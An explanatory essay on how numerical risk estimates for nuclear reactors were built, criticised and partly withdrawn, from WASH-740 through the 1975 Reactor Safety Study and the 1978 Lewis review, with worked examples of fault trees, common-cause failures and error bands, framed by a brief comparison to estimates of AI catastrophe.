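# Why numerical risk estimates for new technologies lose and regain credibility: from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study to AI catastrophe

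## What a calculated risk is and why it is hard to check

A numerical risk estimate states how likely a technology is to cause a given kind of harm within a given time. Statisticians can count harms that happen often, such as road deaths. But a new technology's worst possible accident has usually never happened, so analysts have to calculate its likelihood, and their readers have to decide how far to believe the result.

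The engineer Norman Rasmussen led the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. His team calculated that reactor accidents posed a comparatively small risk to the public. In January 1979, after a critical review, the NRC's commissioners announced that they did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened ten weeks later. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study regained its credibility because Rasmussen's team had identified safety weaknesses that led to the accident. Researchers now estimate the percentage chance that AI will cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, and many of the same doubts apply to their numbers.

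### Likelihood, consequence and frequency

Engineers use "risk" to mean the likelihood of an event together with its consequences. Rasmussen's team illustrated this with driving, where an American's yearly chance of injury was about 1 in 130 and the chance of death about 1 in 4,000. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written at the NRC, breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Many analysts multiply likelihood by consequence and report the product, which is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal but loses information. One death every year and 10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years have the same product, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

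Analysts state the likelihood of a reactor accident as a frequency per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. Ten reactors running for five years make 50 reactor-years. Analysts are most interested in core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to release radioactive material, or the more severe core melt that can follow.

A frequency is an average, so events need not come at regular intervals. If a plant loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 5 in 100 per year, the average gap is 20 years, but two losses may come in one month. At 1 in 10,000 per year, Siu and colleagues call the average gap a theoretical concept, since no plant will last 10,000 years. Analysts can still use the frequency to calculate the chance of an accident over a given period. In a fleet of 100 reactors, each with an accident frequency of 1 in 20,000 per year, the chance of at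 least one accident in 30 years is about 14%.

### Two pumps

Commercial reactors of the type that Rasmussen's team studied had never had a fuel-melting accident, so the team broke the accident into smaller failures, many of them common enough to count, and combined their probabilities. This method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one mishap and traces forward through everything that could follow. A fault tree starts from a failure and traces backward to the circumstances that could have produced it. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the clearest short account of both. A seven-member group under the physicist Harold Lewis wrote this review, known as the "Lewis report", before the commissioners' announcement.

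Suppose a cooling pipe breaks, and the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the fuel under water. The event tree begins at the broken pipe and forks where the pumps should start: on one branch water arrives, on the other it does not. To put a number on the bad branch, the analyst draws a fault tree backward from "no water". Pump A *and* pump B must both have failed. Each pump fails if its motor burns out *or* a valve sticks *or* a mechanic has left it switched off. Say those causes together stop each pump 1 time in 100. If the two pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is

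0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from events that disable both, such as a fire in a shared cable tray. The shared events have a probability of 0.001. The remaining failures, with a probability of 0.009 for each pump, are still independent. The chance of losing both is now

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 900.

Each pump is as reliable as before, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would find no change, but the plant is about eleven times as likely to lose both. Shared events now cause more than nine-tenths of the double failures. Adding a third pump would lower the probability that all the pumps fail independently to 1 in a million, but the combined probability would stay near 1 in 1,000 because a fire could disable all three.

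Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safety systems at once. Lewis and colleagues list fires, earthquakes, floods, sabotage, massive electrical failure and human error among the events that can start one. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. The strength of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is that small failures happen often enough for engineers to learn their rates. But to multiply those rates together, the analyst must make an assumption about whether the failures are independent, and data on that are much harder to collect.

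The rest of the calculation repeats this step many times. *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU*, Garrick's appendix on whether reactor methods could help in assessing nuclear weapons, gives the rule. The frequency of one route through an event tree is the frequency of the first mishap multiplied by the fraction of cases that take each later fork, *given everything that has already happened on that route*. If the pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years, the route to an uncooled core occurs once in a million reactor-years with independent pumps and about once in 90,000 with the shared cause. Adding the frequencies of all the routes gives the total.

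Real plants don't fit the diagrams exactly. A valve may be leaking rather than fully open or shut, and fires vary in size. A complete tree might also have billions of paths, so analysts keep only the ones they think matter.

### Judgement, averages and error bands

Some of the numbers in the trees come from reactor records and some from similar equipment in other industries. Others are subjective probabilities, which are numbers expressing an expert's degree of belief. Rasmussen's team could not have reached a quantitative conclusion without them, and Lewis and colleagues defended their use with the example of a horse race. The starting odds are only opinion, yet over many races they match the results remarkably well. But handicappers can check their opinions against new results every few minutes. The reviewers were much warier of opinion about events nobody has experienced, such as the bursting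 of a reactor's pressure vessel. They also pointed out that the team had used subjective probabilities only for individual steps, not for a core melt as a whole.

Uncertainty about the inputs makes the result uncertain too. Garrick recommends expressing this uncertainty as a "probability of frequency," a curve that shows how probable each possible accident frequency is, given the evidence. An analyst might be 90% confident, for example, that the frequency lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, a range called the error band.

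Such curves are usually lopsided, with a long tail of high values, so it matters which single number the analyst quotes. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below 1 in a million per reactor-year and a 5% chance of being above 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, and the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean, which weights every possible value by its probability, is about 1 in 37,000 because the unlikely high values pull it up. Calculating the expected number of accidents requires the mean, which gives 0.27 for 100 such plants over a century. Using the median instead would give 0.1. Rasmussen's team reported medians, but some readers mistook them for means and so thought the predicted failure rates were lower than they were.

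An error band covers only the uncertainties that the analysts included. The *Reactor Safety Study* gives its probabilities an error band of a factor of five in either direction, so the band around an estimate of 1 in 20,000 would run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. If the analysts missed a way that a disaster could happen, or wrongly assumed that two pumps fail independently, the true probability can lie well outside the band. Lewis and colleagues were certain that the study's bands were too narrow but could not say by how much.

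### Why a clean record proves little

The obvious way to check a calculated risk is to wait and count accidents, but this takes impossibly long when the risk is very small. Suppose reactors have run for n reactor-years without an accident, and the true chance of an accident in each reactor-year is p. The probability of this accident-free record is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

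In 1975 Rasmussen's team could cite about 200 reactor-years without fuel melting. The upper bound on the probability of a melt was therefore 3/200, or about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Lowering that bound to 1 in 20,000, roughly the study's own estimate for a core melt, would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

If the true accident frequency was 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of 200 reactor-years without an accident was 99%. If it was 1 in 1,000, twenty times worse, the chance was still 82%, so the clean record hardly distinguishes the two. An accident would have been much stronger evidence. At a true frequency of 1 in 20,000, the chance of one in those first 200 reactor-years was about 1 in 100, and if one had happened, a reasonable observer would have started to doubt the figure. An estimate of a rare disaster can therefore lose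 credibility after a single accident, but it can gain credibility from an accident-free record only over generations.

Even 600 years of waiting would not be a clean test, because the reactors would change. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves was the main contributor to the chance of a core melt in one of the two reactor types it studied. By 1978 the affected plants had acted on this finding and dealt with the problem, so the estimate no longer described them. Pooling reactor-years from different plants also assumes that the plants are interchangeable. Siu and colleagues reject that assumption because risk depends heavily on details of design and site, and calculated core damage frequencies at US plants differ by more than a factor of ten.

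One accident does not settle the number either. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 US reactor-years. Treating all the plants as alike, they estimate a frequency of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% range from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250. A figure of 1 in 20,000 is well within that range.

Analysts therefore fall back on indirect checks. They compare the assumed failure rates of pumps and valves with operating records, submit the model to reviewers, and study small incidents for signs of what the trees left out. These checks are useful, but they test the estimates for individual parts better than the assumptions about how the parts combine.

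### The list, the ranking and the total

A risk study contains a list of routes to disaster, a ranking of those routes by importance, and an overall probability. Each can be right while the others are wrong. A study might list three routes with probabilities of 30, 15 and 5 in a million per reactor-year, which add up to 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If every figure is ten times too low, the total is also ten times too low, but the ranking is still right. If the analysts have missed a fourth route at 100 in a million, the true total is three times the stated one and the list lacks the most dangerous route, although the other three are in the right order. If the figures for the first two routes are swapped, the total is still right, but the plant's owner will spend money on the wrong repair.

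No list of accident routes can be complete in a mathematical sense, so Lewis and colleagues asked whether the analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions. A missing route always makes the estimated total too low. The best evidence of a gap is an incident missing from the list, which is why engineers watch for precursors, events that go part of the way to a serious accident.

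The ranking is often the most reliable of the three because it is relative, so an error that affects every route equally cancels out. The same is true when comparing one plant before and after a repair. Uneven errors still distort these comparisons. If analysts underestimate common causes, for example, they will rank the routes that depend on backup equipment too low.

The overall probability is an absolute estimate, so every error in the list and in the numbers affects it, though errors can offset one another. The reviewers found that some assumptions made the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figures too high and others made them too low, and they could not tell whether the total was too high or too low. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. Some of his colleagues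 were more hopeful. They argued that if the study had missed a major route to an accident, precursors should have begun to appear after several hundred reactor-years, and nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry.

People can believe one of the three and reject another, as the commissioners did in January 1979. Hendrie and his colleagues accepted that the study had successfully mapped many accident sequences. They let their staff keep using such methods to rank sequences where the data were good enough, but they disowned the overall figure. The accident at Three Mile Island then restored the study's standing because it involved weaknesses that Rasmussen's team had identified. This supported the study's list of sequences but was no evidence for a low total, because at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, a core accident within the first several hundred reactor-years would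 have been very unlikely.

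## 1957 to 1975: how reactor accidents were given a probability

In 1957 an American government study estimated how many people a major reactor accident could kill, but could not calculate how likely such an accident was. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in January 1975, and Congress had also told it to interest private companies in nuclear power. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), the companies worried about their liability after a catastrophe, so the AEC commissioned the study to estimate how much damage was possible.

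Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote the 1957 report known by its document number, WASH-740. They considered an accident in which a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) failed. They estimated that the worst case would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year, limiting reactor operators' liability for accidents.

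Brookhaven's analysts were looking for an upper limit on the damage, because Congress wanted to know how large the claims might be. They polled experts to estimate how likely an accident was. The AEC summarised the answers as "exceedingly low", around 1 in a million per reactor-year, and added that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Bartel (2016) reports in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that some of the experts had refused to give a number because they thought any answer would lend credence to the idea that such a number could be found.

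General Electric (GE) had already tried to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. It ran the AEC's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, and in 1953 its statistics director there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would estimate the probability of each one and combine the results, much as Rasmussen's team did twenty years later. Within eight months GE concluded that it could not get realistic answers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the failure records were in the wrong form, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew the other's field.

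Regulators relied instead on "design-basis accidents", a list of accidents that they considered credible and that every plant had to withstand. The list included a major pipe break but not a meteor strike. Deciding which accidents were credible meant judging their probabilities, but regulators did not have to write those probabilities down.

### Estimates that differed by a factor of trillions

In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC in Congress, asked for an update of WASH-740. One member expected a more favourable result because of the safety systems on newer reactors. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might give higher estimates of the consequences. He was right, and the worst-case estimate rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

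The AEC looked for a probability to put beside this figure. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes two attempts in his ANS article. The Planning Research Corporation, using the little operating data available, estimated that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. That was only a ceiling, but it allowed for two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which mixed judgement, failure data and system diagrams, ran from 1 in 10^8 to 1 in 10^16 per reactor-year. At the high end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. At the low end, the average wait would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. (Bartel attributes this second range to the outside contractor and does not mention the figure of 1 in 500.)

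The highest and lowest of these numbers differ by a factor of 20 trillion. AEC staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update. According to Bartel, the agency attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

Estimates differed in a similar way for "scram" failures, in which a reactor's rapid shutdown system does not work. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that these systems fail about once in every 1,000 times they are needed. Mishaps that required a shutdown, such as losing the water supply to the steam system, happened about once a year at each plant, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average about one failed shutdown a year. GE put the chance of such an accident at 2.4 × 10^-15, or about 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense" and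 told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

Assuming that devices fail independently can easily produce a number as small as GE's. If five devices each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, all five will fail together once in 10^15 demands. Epler had allowed for failures with a common cause, and one had already occurred at a West German reactor, where a defect disabled the shutdown relays.

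The dispute led AEC staff to informally write down their first numerical safety goal. The probability of a major accident should be no more than 1 in a million per reactor-year, and the probability of any single route to one no more than 1 in 10 million. Nobody could check whether a plant met this goal, because by the 3/n rule, showing that one route was that unlikely would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident.

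### Why the AEC wanted a number by 1972

Until 1966 the AEC could assume that the containment would hold even if the fuel melted. That year, experts reviewing proposed reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York realised that the molten core of such a large reactor might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that defenders of nuclear power could then no longer call widespread damage impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable.

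Two engineers proposed ways to use such probabilities. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought that regulators chose their design-basis accidents arbitrarily. In 1967 he suggested plotting a range of accidents on a graph, with probability on one axis and the amount of radioactive iodine released on the other. A limit line across the graph would show which combinations were acceptable. Farmer bent the line to make the limit stricter for large releases, because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

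In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used accident records, disease data and insurance tables to plot the risks and benefits of nuclear power and many other technologies, hoping to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" By his calculations, nuclear power was safer than almost all the others. Starr thought that overcautious experts had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs", and that comparisons would win the public over. Later researchers found that public attitudes also depended on how much people trusted the experts. A comparison like Starr's also needed a believable accident probability, which the AEC did not have.

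Political pressure made the gap urgent. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked in 1970 for the unpublished update of WASH-740, and the AEC refused but promised him a new study. It planned to give the study about $200,000 and a few staff, but they were busy with licence applications and made no progress. In 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental impact statements. The AEC had been leaving out the worst accidents as not credible because it judged their probability to be 1 in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to support that claim with more than its own judgement.

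Meanwhile, small-scale tests in Idaho had suggested that emergency cooling might not work as designed. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the AEC tried to keep these results from the public and Congress, but the attempt became known. During the controversy, Senator John Pastore asked the AEC for a quantitative, probabilistic evaluation of reactor safety. The AEC first responded with a report that lacked the numbers he wanted, so it began the *Reactor Safety Study* in the summer of 1972.

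People inside the agency wanted different things from it. R. E. Hollingsworth, the general manager, thought it would "bury" WASH-740. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, hoped risk assessment would help regulators settle technical disputes such as the one over failed shutdowns.

Neither Hanauer nor Rasmussen was sure that the study could be done. Hanauer had earlier written that analysts could not yet show that they had considered every kind of failure, that their models matched real accidents, or that they had enough data. After meeting Rasmussen in March 1972, he asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him to expect "a significant lack of precision in our final result". In its written instructions that August, the AEC also conceded that some results would be imprecise.

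Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, remembered the failed update and did not want Rasmussen to calculate deaths until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he joked. Ramey gave way in May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough figure of 1 in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Wellock calls this figure "more judgment than method", because the team had not yet done much fault-tree work. That September Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the study to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC was counting on a reassuring answer well before the analysts had calculated one, so outsiders had good reason to be suspicious.

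### How Rasmussen's team made the calculation

The Reactor Safety Study took 60 people, 70 person-years and about $4 million over three years, according to the executive summary that the NRC published in October 1975. About ten of the team were AEC employees, and the rest came from national laboratories, universities and private companies such as Boeing, which supplied experience with fault trees. Engineers at Bell Labs had invented these diagrams in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. Before the study, nuclear engineers had mostly used them to compare designs, because the absolute numbers were so uncertain.

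The team analysed two reactors in detail. Surry 1 in Virginia was a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water from boiling and makes steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania was a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operating.

Each event tree began with either a break that let the cooling water escape or a "transient", a disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down. A simplified tree for a large pipe break branches on whether there is electric power, whether emergency cooling works, whether sprays and filters remove radioactivity from the air, and whether the containment holds. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 possible routes. But nothing else works without electricity, so the branch with no power needs no further forks, and the number of routes falls by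 about half. The analysts counted a partial failure of a safety system as a complete one, and assumed that a core either melted entirely or not at all. They ended up with roughly 1,000 routes to a melted core.

The analysts used fault trees to estimate the probability at each fork. To find the chance of losing electric power, for example, they worked down through failures of the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators to parts whose failure rates they could look up.

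Reactors had not run long enough to provide most of those rates, so the team borrowed them from other industries, including fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. Specialists raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. The highest plausible rate for a part was still typically 10 or 100 times the lowest, and in a few cases 1,000 times. The team used a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly drew a rate for each part at random from its range and recalculated the probability of system failure. The spread of the results gave the error band for that probability.

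One of the main routes at Surry shows how the numbers fit together. Plants lost outside power about 0.2 times a year. The backup system for removing heat then failed 1.5 times in 10,000, and one time in five the grid stayed down for more than about an hour, too long to save the core. The frequency of this route is

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or 6 in a million per reactor-year.

The middle number already reflects one dependence, because the backup system was less reliable in a blackout. With outside power available, it would fail only 4 times in 100,000. In a blackout, its electric pumps relied on diesel generators, one of which Surry shared between two reactors. Engineers can find such a link by studying the plant's design. Other shared causes are harder to foresee, and the main report calls dependent failures the "most uncertain area in the study".

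The team then estimated how much radioactivity would escape on each route. They ran a computer model on 38 representative cases for Surry and sorted the results into nine release categories, compared with five for Peach Bottom. In the worst category, a steam explosion bursts both the reactor vessel and the containment. In the most likely category involving a melted core, the fuel melts down through the floor and the soil traps much of the radioactivity. Because the analysts might have put some routes in the wrong category, they assigned 10% of each category's probability to the next category up and 10% to the next one down. This raised the probability of one of the milder categories from under 1 in a million to 6 in a million.

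A consequence model then estimated the harm by combining each release with 90 samples of real weather from six typical sites and with census figures for the people living in each direction from the plants. The analysts assumed that people up to about 25 miles downwind would evacuate. They treated the release, the weather and the population as independent and multiplied their probabilities for each of the 140,000 combinations.

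Finally, the Reactor Safety Study extended its results to the 100 reactors expected to be running by about 1980. It took a weighted average of the results for the two plants, since there would be about twice as many reactors of Surry's type, and multiplied by 100. It argued that this would, if anything, overstate the risk, because most of the 100 plants were newer designs built to stricter rules. It also warned against applying the figures to more than 100 plants or beyond the following five to ten years.

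### What they found

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a core melt at 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year for Surry and 3 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom. The weighted average was 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 17,000 in the draft of August 1974. This was about 50 times the 1 in a million that nuclear experts often quoted, so the sponsors' hopes had evidently not determined this part of the result.

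The team also changed the ranking of the dangers. Regulators had treated the sudden rupture of a large pipe as the ultimate design-basis accident, but at Surry it contributed only about 3 in a million. Breaks between half an inch and two inches across contributed about 20 in a million, more than any other kind of accident. Small breaks were more common than large ones, and the emergency systems for handling them were not much more reliable. Operators had to realign the cooling system by hand after a pipe break, and the chance of a mistake largely determined the chance that long-term cooling would fail.

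At Surry, two check valves in a row kept reactor water at 2,250 pounds per square inch out of pipes built for 600. If one stuck open, nobody would know until the other broke, and the water would then escape outside the containment. This accident had a frequency of 4 in a million per reactor-year, but it accounted for about half the probability of the second-worst release category. The analysts calculated that testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

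The Reactor Safety Study concluded that core melts were likelier than experts had thought, but that most would do little harm outside the plant. It estimated that only 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people within a year of the accident. It called these deaths "early" to distinguish them from deaths caused by cancers that appear later.

| Accident | Chance per reactor-year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
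|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| About 3,300 early deaths (largest calculated) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The largest accident in the table would kill almost as many people as the worst case in WASH-740. Rasmussen's team thought an accident on that scale was possible, but most of the reassurance came from the probability they gave it. Such an accident would require the largest release, bad weather and a wind blowing towards a crowded area, a combination they expected in fewer than 1 in 10,000 core melts.

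The main report roughly checks its core-melt figure against almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident affecting the public. The analysts concluded that the true probability was below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, a limit only 20 times their own estimate. This is weak support, because military reactors differ from commercial ones and the 3/n rule, which gives a 95% upper limit when no events have occurred, puts that limit at about 1 in 670.

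### What the public heard

Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, gave Congress the first results in 1974. According to Bartel, Ray said that a serious accident was about as likely as a poker player getting four of a kind twice in a row. The main report uses the same hands, but to illustrate how to calculate the chance of a rare event from the chances of more common ones. Critics objected to Ray's comparison because the odds of a poker hand can be calculated exactly, whereas the accident figure depended on borrowed failure rates and a list of ways an accident could happen that might be incomplete.

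The executive summary used many comparisons of this kind. They originated with Ramey, who had added a section in Starr's style comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones. The summary put a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident, with 100 reactors running, at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. To get the reactor figure, the team took an average of 3 early deaths per 100,000 reactor-years, or 0.003 deaths a year for 100 reactors, and divided it by the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a plant.

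The summary also says that a reactor accident killing 1,000 people is about as likely as a meteor killing that many by striking a US population centre. It puts both at 1 in a million a year. With the study's error factor of five, the reactor figure could be anywhere from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 200,000. The summary mentions that factor in notes under the graphs, but the tables and the question-and-answer pages, which most readers would find easier to follow, give only single numbers.

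The summary omits some of the main report's cautions. The main report describes the techniques as "deceptively simple in appearance" and warns against "plunging headlong" into using them for design or regulation. It also says that the calculations left out sabotage because the team had found no convincing way to estimate its probability, which the summary does not mention. Both documents acknowledge that nobody can prove the list of accidents complete, and both leave it to society to decide what risk is acceptable.

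The most important difference concerns cancer deaths, which the summary leaves out of its comparisons with meteors, fires and air crashes. Those comparisons count only early deaths because, according to a footnote, there were no figures for the delayed effects of the other disasters. A separate table gives cancer deaths, but it stops at an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year, which would cause 170 a year. The main report also covers the largest accident, which would cause 1,500 a year. Most of these deaths would occur between 10 and 40 years after the accident, so the totals would be roughly 5,000 and 45,000. The study predicted fewer than ten early deaths from the smaller accident.

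## 1975 to 1979: the criticism and the partial withdrawal

When the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975, its chairman called it "a soundly based and impressive work". The agency told reporters that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Physicists, other federal agencies, a campaigning group and a congressman then objected to the study, some to its arithmetic and others to how the NRC was using the results. A later chairman sent Congress a statement that quoted the 1975 praise and withdrew part of it (Hendrie, 1979).

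### The first critics

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called for a quantitative study of reactor accidents, and it later hired an Idaho engineering firm to check the draft. By January 1977 the agency still had two main disagreements with Rasmussen's team. Its estimate of later cancers differed from the team's by a factor of four, and it thought the rapid-shutdown system of a boiling-water reactor was ten times more likely to fail than the team had calculated. William Rowe, who ran the agency's radiation programmes, explained these disagreements to the NRC's outside safety advisers, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Minutes of the ACRS Reactor Safety Study Working Group Meeting* (1977).

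Rowe thought the study was a considerable advance and worried more about misuse. The results gave only a rough idea of the risk to people near any particular plant. Rowe also wanted the NRC to decide how much risk was acceptable, a question that comparisons with other dangers could not settle. The EPA had raised the question in July 1976 and not received a direct answer.

The American Physical Society set up its own reactor safety group under Harold Lewis in 1975. Frank von Hippel's subcommittee examined how the draft treated the long-term consequences of an accident, and the physicists disagreed with Rasmussen's team about cancer deaths. Lewis told the advisers in 1977 that a meeting had resolved the major differences, but he still lacked confidence in the absolute probabilities. Von Hippel thought the final numbers were of the right order of magnitude, although he had not had time to review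 the new analysis properly. He did not think the study was ready for use in policy.

J. Yellin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rejected the attempt to calculate absolute probabilities, arguing that nobody could list every sequence of failures or estimate how failures would interact. He proposed adding passive barriers to limit the harm from an accident and comparing nuclear safety systems with similar systems in other industries. John Arnold, who chaired the meeting, doubted that the comparison would work for very rare events, because collecting enough data would take too long.

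Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day, told the same meeting that it was not presented as useful for policy decisions and that the NRC was not using it to make them. This is hard to reconcile with the AEC's 1972 statement to Congress that the study would provide a basis for recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act's liability limits. Congressman Morris Udall of Arizona, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, believed that supporters of the act had used the study improperly to help renew it. He said so in January 1979 in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

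The Union of Concerned Scientists, which the MIT physicist Henry Kendall had co-founded, published a 200-page critique in August 1977. Kendall argued that the uncertainties were too large to rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he did not claim that anyone had proved they were. The group also accused Rasmussen's team of avoiding unfavourable evidence about the quality of reactor construction.

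### A deliberately mixed panel

Udall held hearings on the study in June 1976. The following March he asked the NRC to convene a group that included critics and have it write a new executive summary, because he believed the existing one gave a misleading impression of certainty. Marcus Rowden, then the NRC's chairman, refused. He replied that a second summary by other people would not change the fact that the first represented its authors' views. He instead offered a review of the outside comments and of newer risk methods. Udall accepted this in June, but insisted that the reviewers state clearly how accurate the study was and what its limits were.

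Levine approached Lewis to chair the review, and the two of them drafted its charter and list of members. One of the study's leaders therefore helped to choose the people who would judge it. But they did not choose a friendly panel. Lewis and colleagues describe a group that included critics, defenders and people who had taken no position:

- Herbert Kouts had directed reactor safety research at the AEC and then at the NRC.
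- Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power companies' research organisation.
- Rowe came from the EPA.
- Von Hippel had publicly criticised the study.
- Robert Budnitz, like von Hippel, had served in the physicists' group under Lewis.
- Fredrik Zachariasen was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

In May 1978, during the review, Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy at the NRC. Lewis kept him on the panel and wrote to Hendrie that other members had prior biases, on both sides, that were more open to criticism than this job. He added that he could not accept that only people with no experience of a subject were credible. The seven members met twelve times and delivered their report in September 1978. They still had their biases, but their agreements were more informative because a former head of AEC safety research had signed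 the criticism of the study and a well-known critic had signed most of the praise for its method.

### The square root of two guesses

The team's treatment of common-cause failures caused more anger than any other part of the mathematics. The calculation was precise enough for critics to show the mistake, whereas in most disputes over engineering judgement each side could only tell the other that it was wrong. Lewis and colleagues did not think the treatment caused the most anger because it had the largest effect on the conclusions.

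The analysts often had to estimate the chance that several parts would fail together without knowing how closely the failures were linked. They calculated one probability as if the failures were independent and another as if they were strongly linked, then took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). They called this the "square-root bounding model".

The reviewers' example was three adjacent control rods in a boiling-water reactor. Control rods stop the nuclear chain reaction when they enter the core. The chance that any one rod would fail was 1 in 10,000, or 10^-4. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

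10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-12.

For the upper bound, the team assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all three do:

10^-2 × 10^-4 = 10^-6.

The geometric mean of the two is

√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9, or 1 in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10^-7, or 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher.

The team took the geometric mean because it assumed that the uncertainty followed a log-normal curve, on which a value ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. This gave 10^-9, the midpoint between 10^-12 and 10^-6 on a logarithmic scale. The method works only if the curve has that shape and the two bounds lie equally far from its middle, and the reviewers saw no reason to believe either. They thought the lower bound was absurdly low, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

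An absurdly low lower bound greatly reduces a geometric mean. If the lower bound had been 10^-8 instead of 10^-12, the geometric mean would have risen a hundredfold, to 10^-7, while the ordinary average would have changed by about 1%. The team's method therefore gave the least believable number as much influence as the one with some experimental support.

Taking the log-normal assumption literally also causes a problem. The geometric mean of the two bounds is the median of the curve, and the curve's mean can be much higher. If the bounds mark the 5% and 95% points, the mean is about 7 in a million, which is above the upper bound. With bounds a million times apart, the data could not support any single number. The reviewers recommended giving a range in such cases, if it was narrow enough to be useful, and carrying it through the rest of the calculation.

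### How much the shutdown error mattered

The figure of 1 in a billion applied to one particular set of three rods, and the error for the whole shutdown system was much smaller. NRC staff later estimated the system's reliability from experience. They knew of one failure in 659 reactor-years, the defective relays at a West German reactor, which gives a rate of about 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. If operators test the system every month, a defect will go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The chance that the system would be out of action when needed was therefore about 6 in 100,000, four or five times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate.

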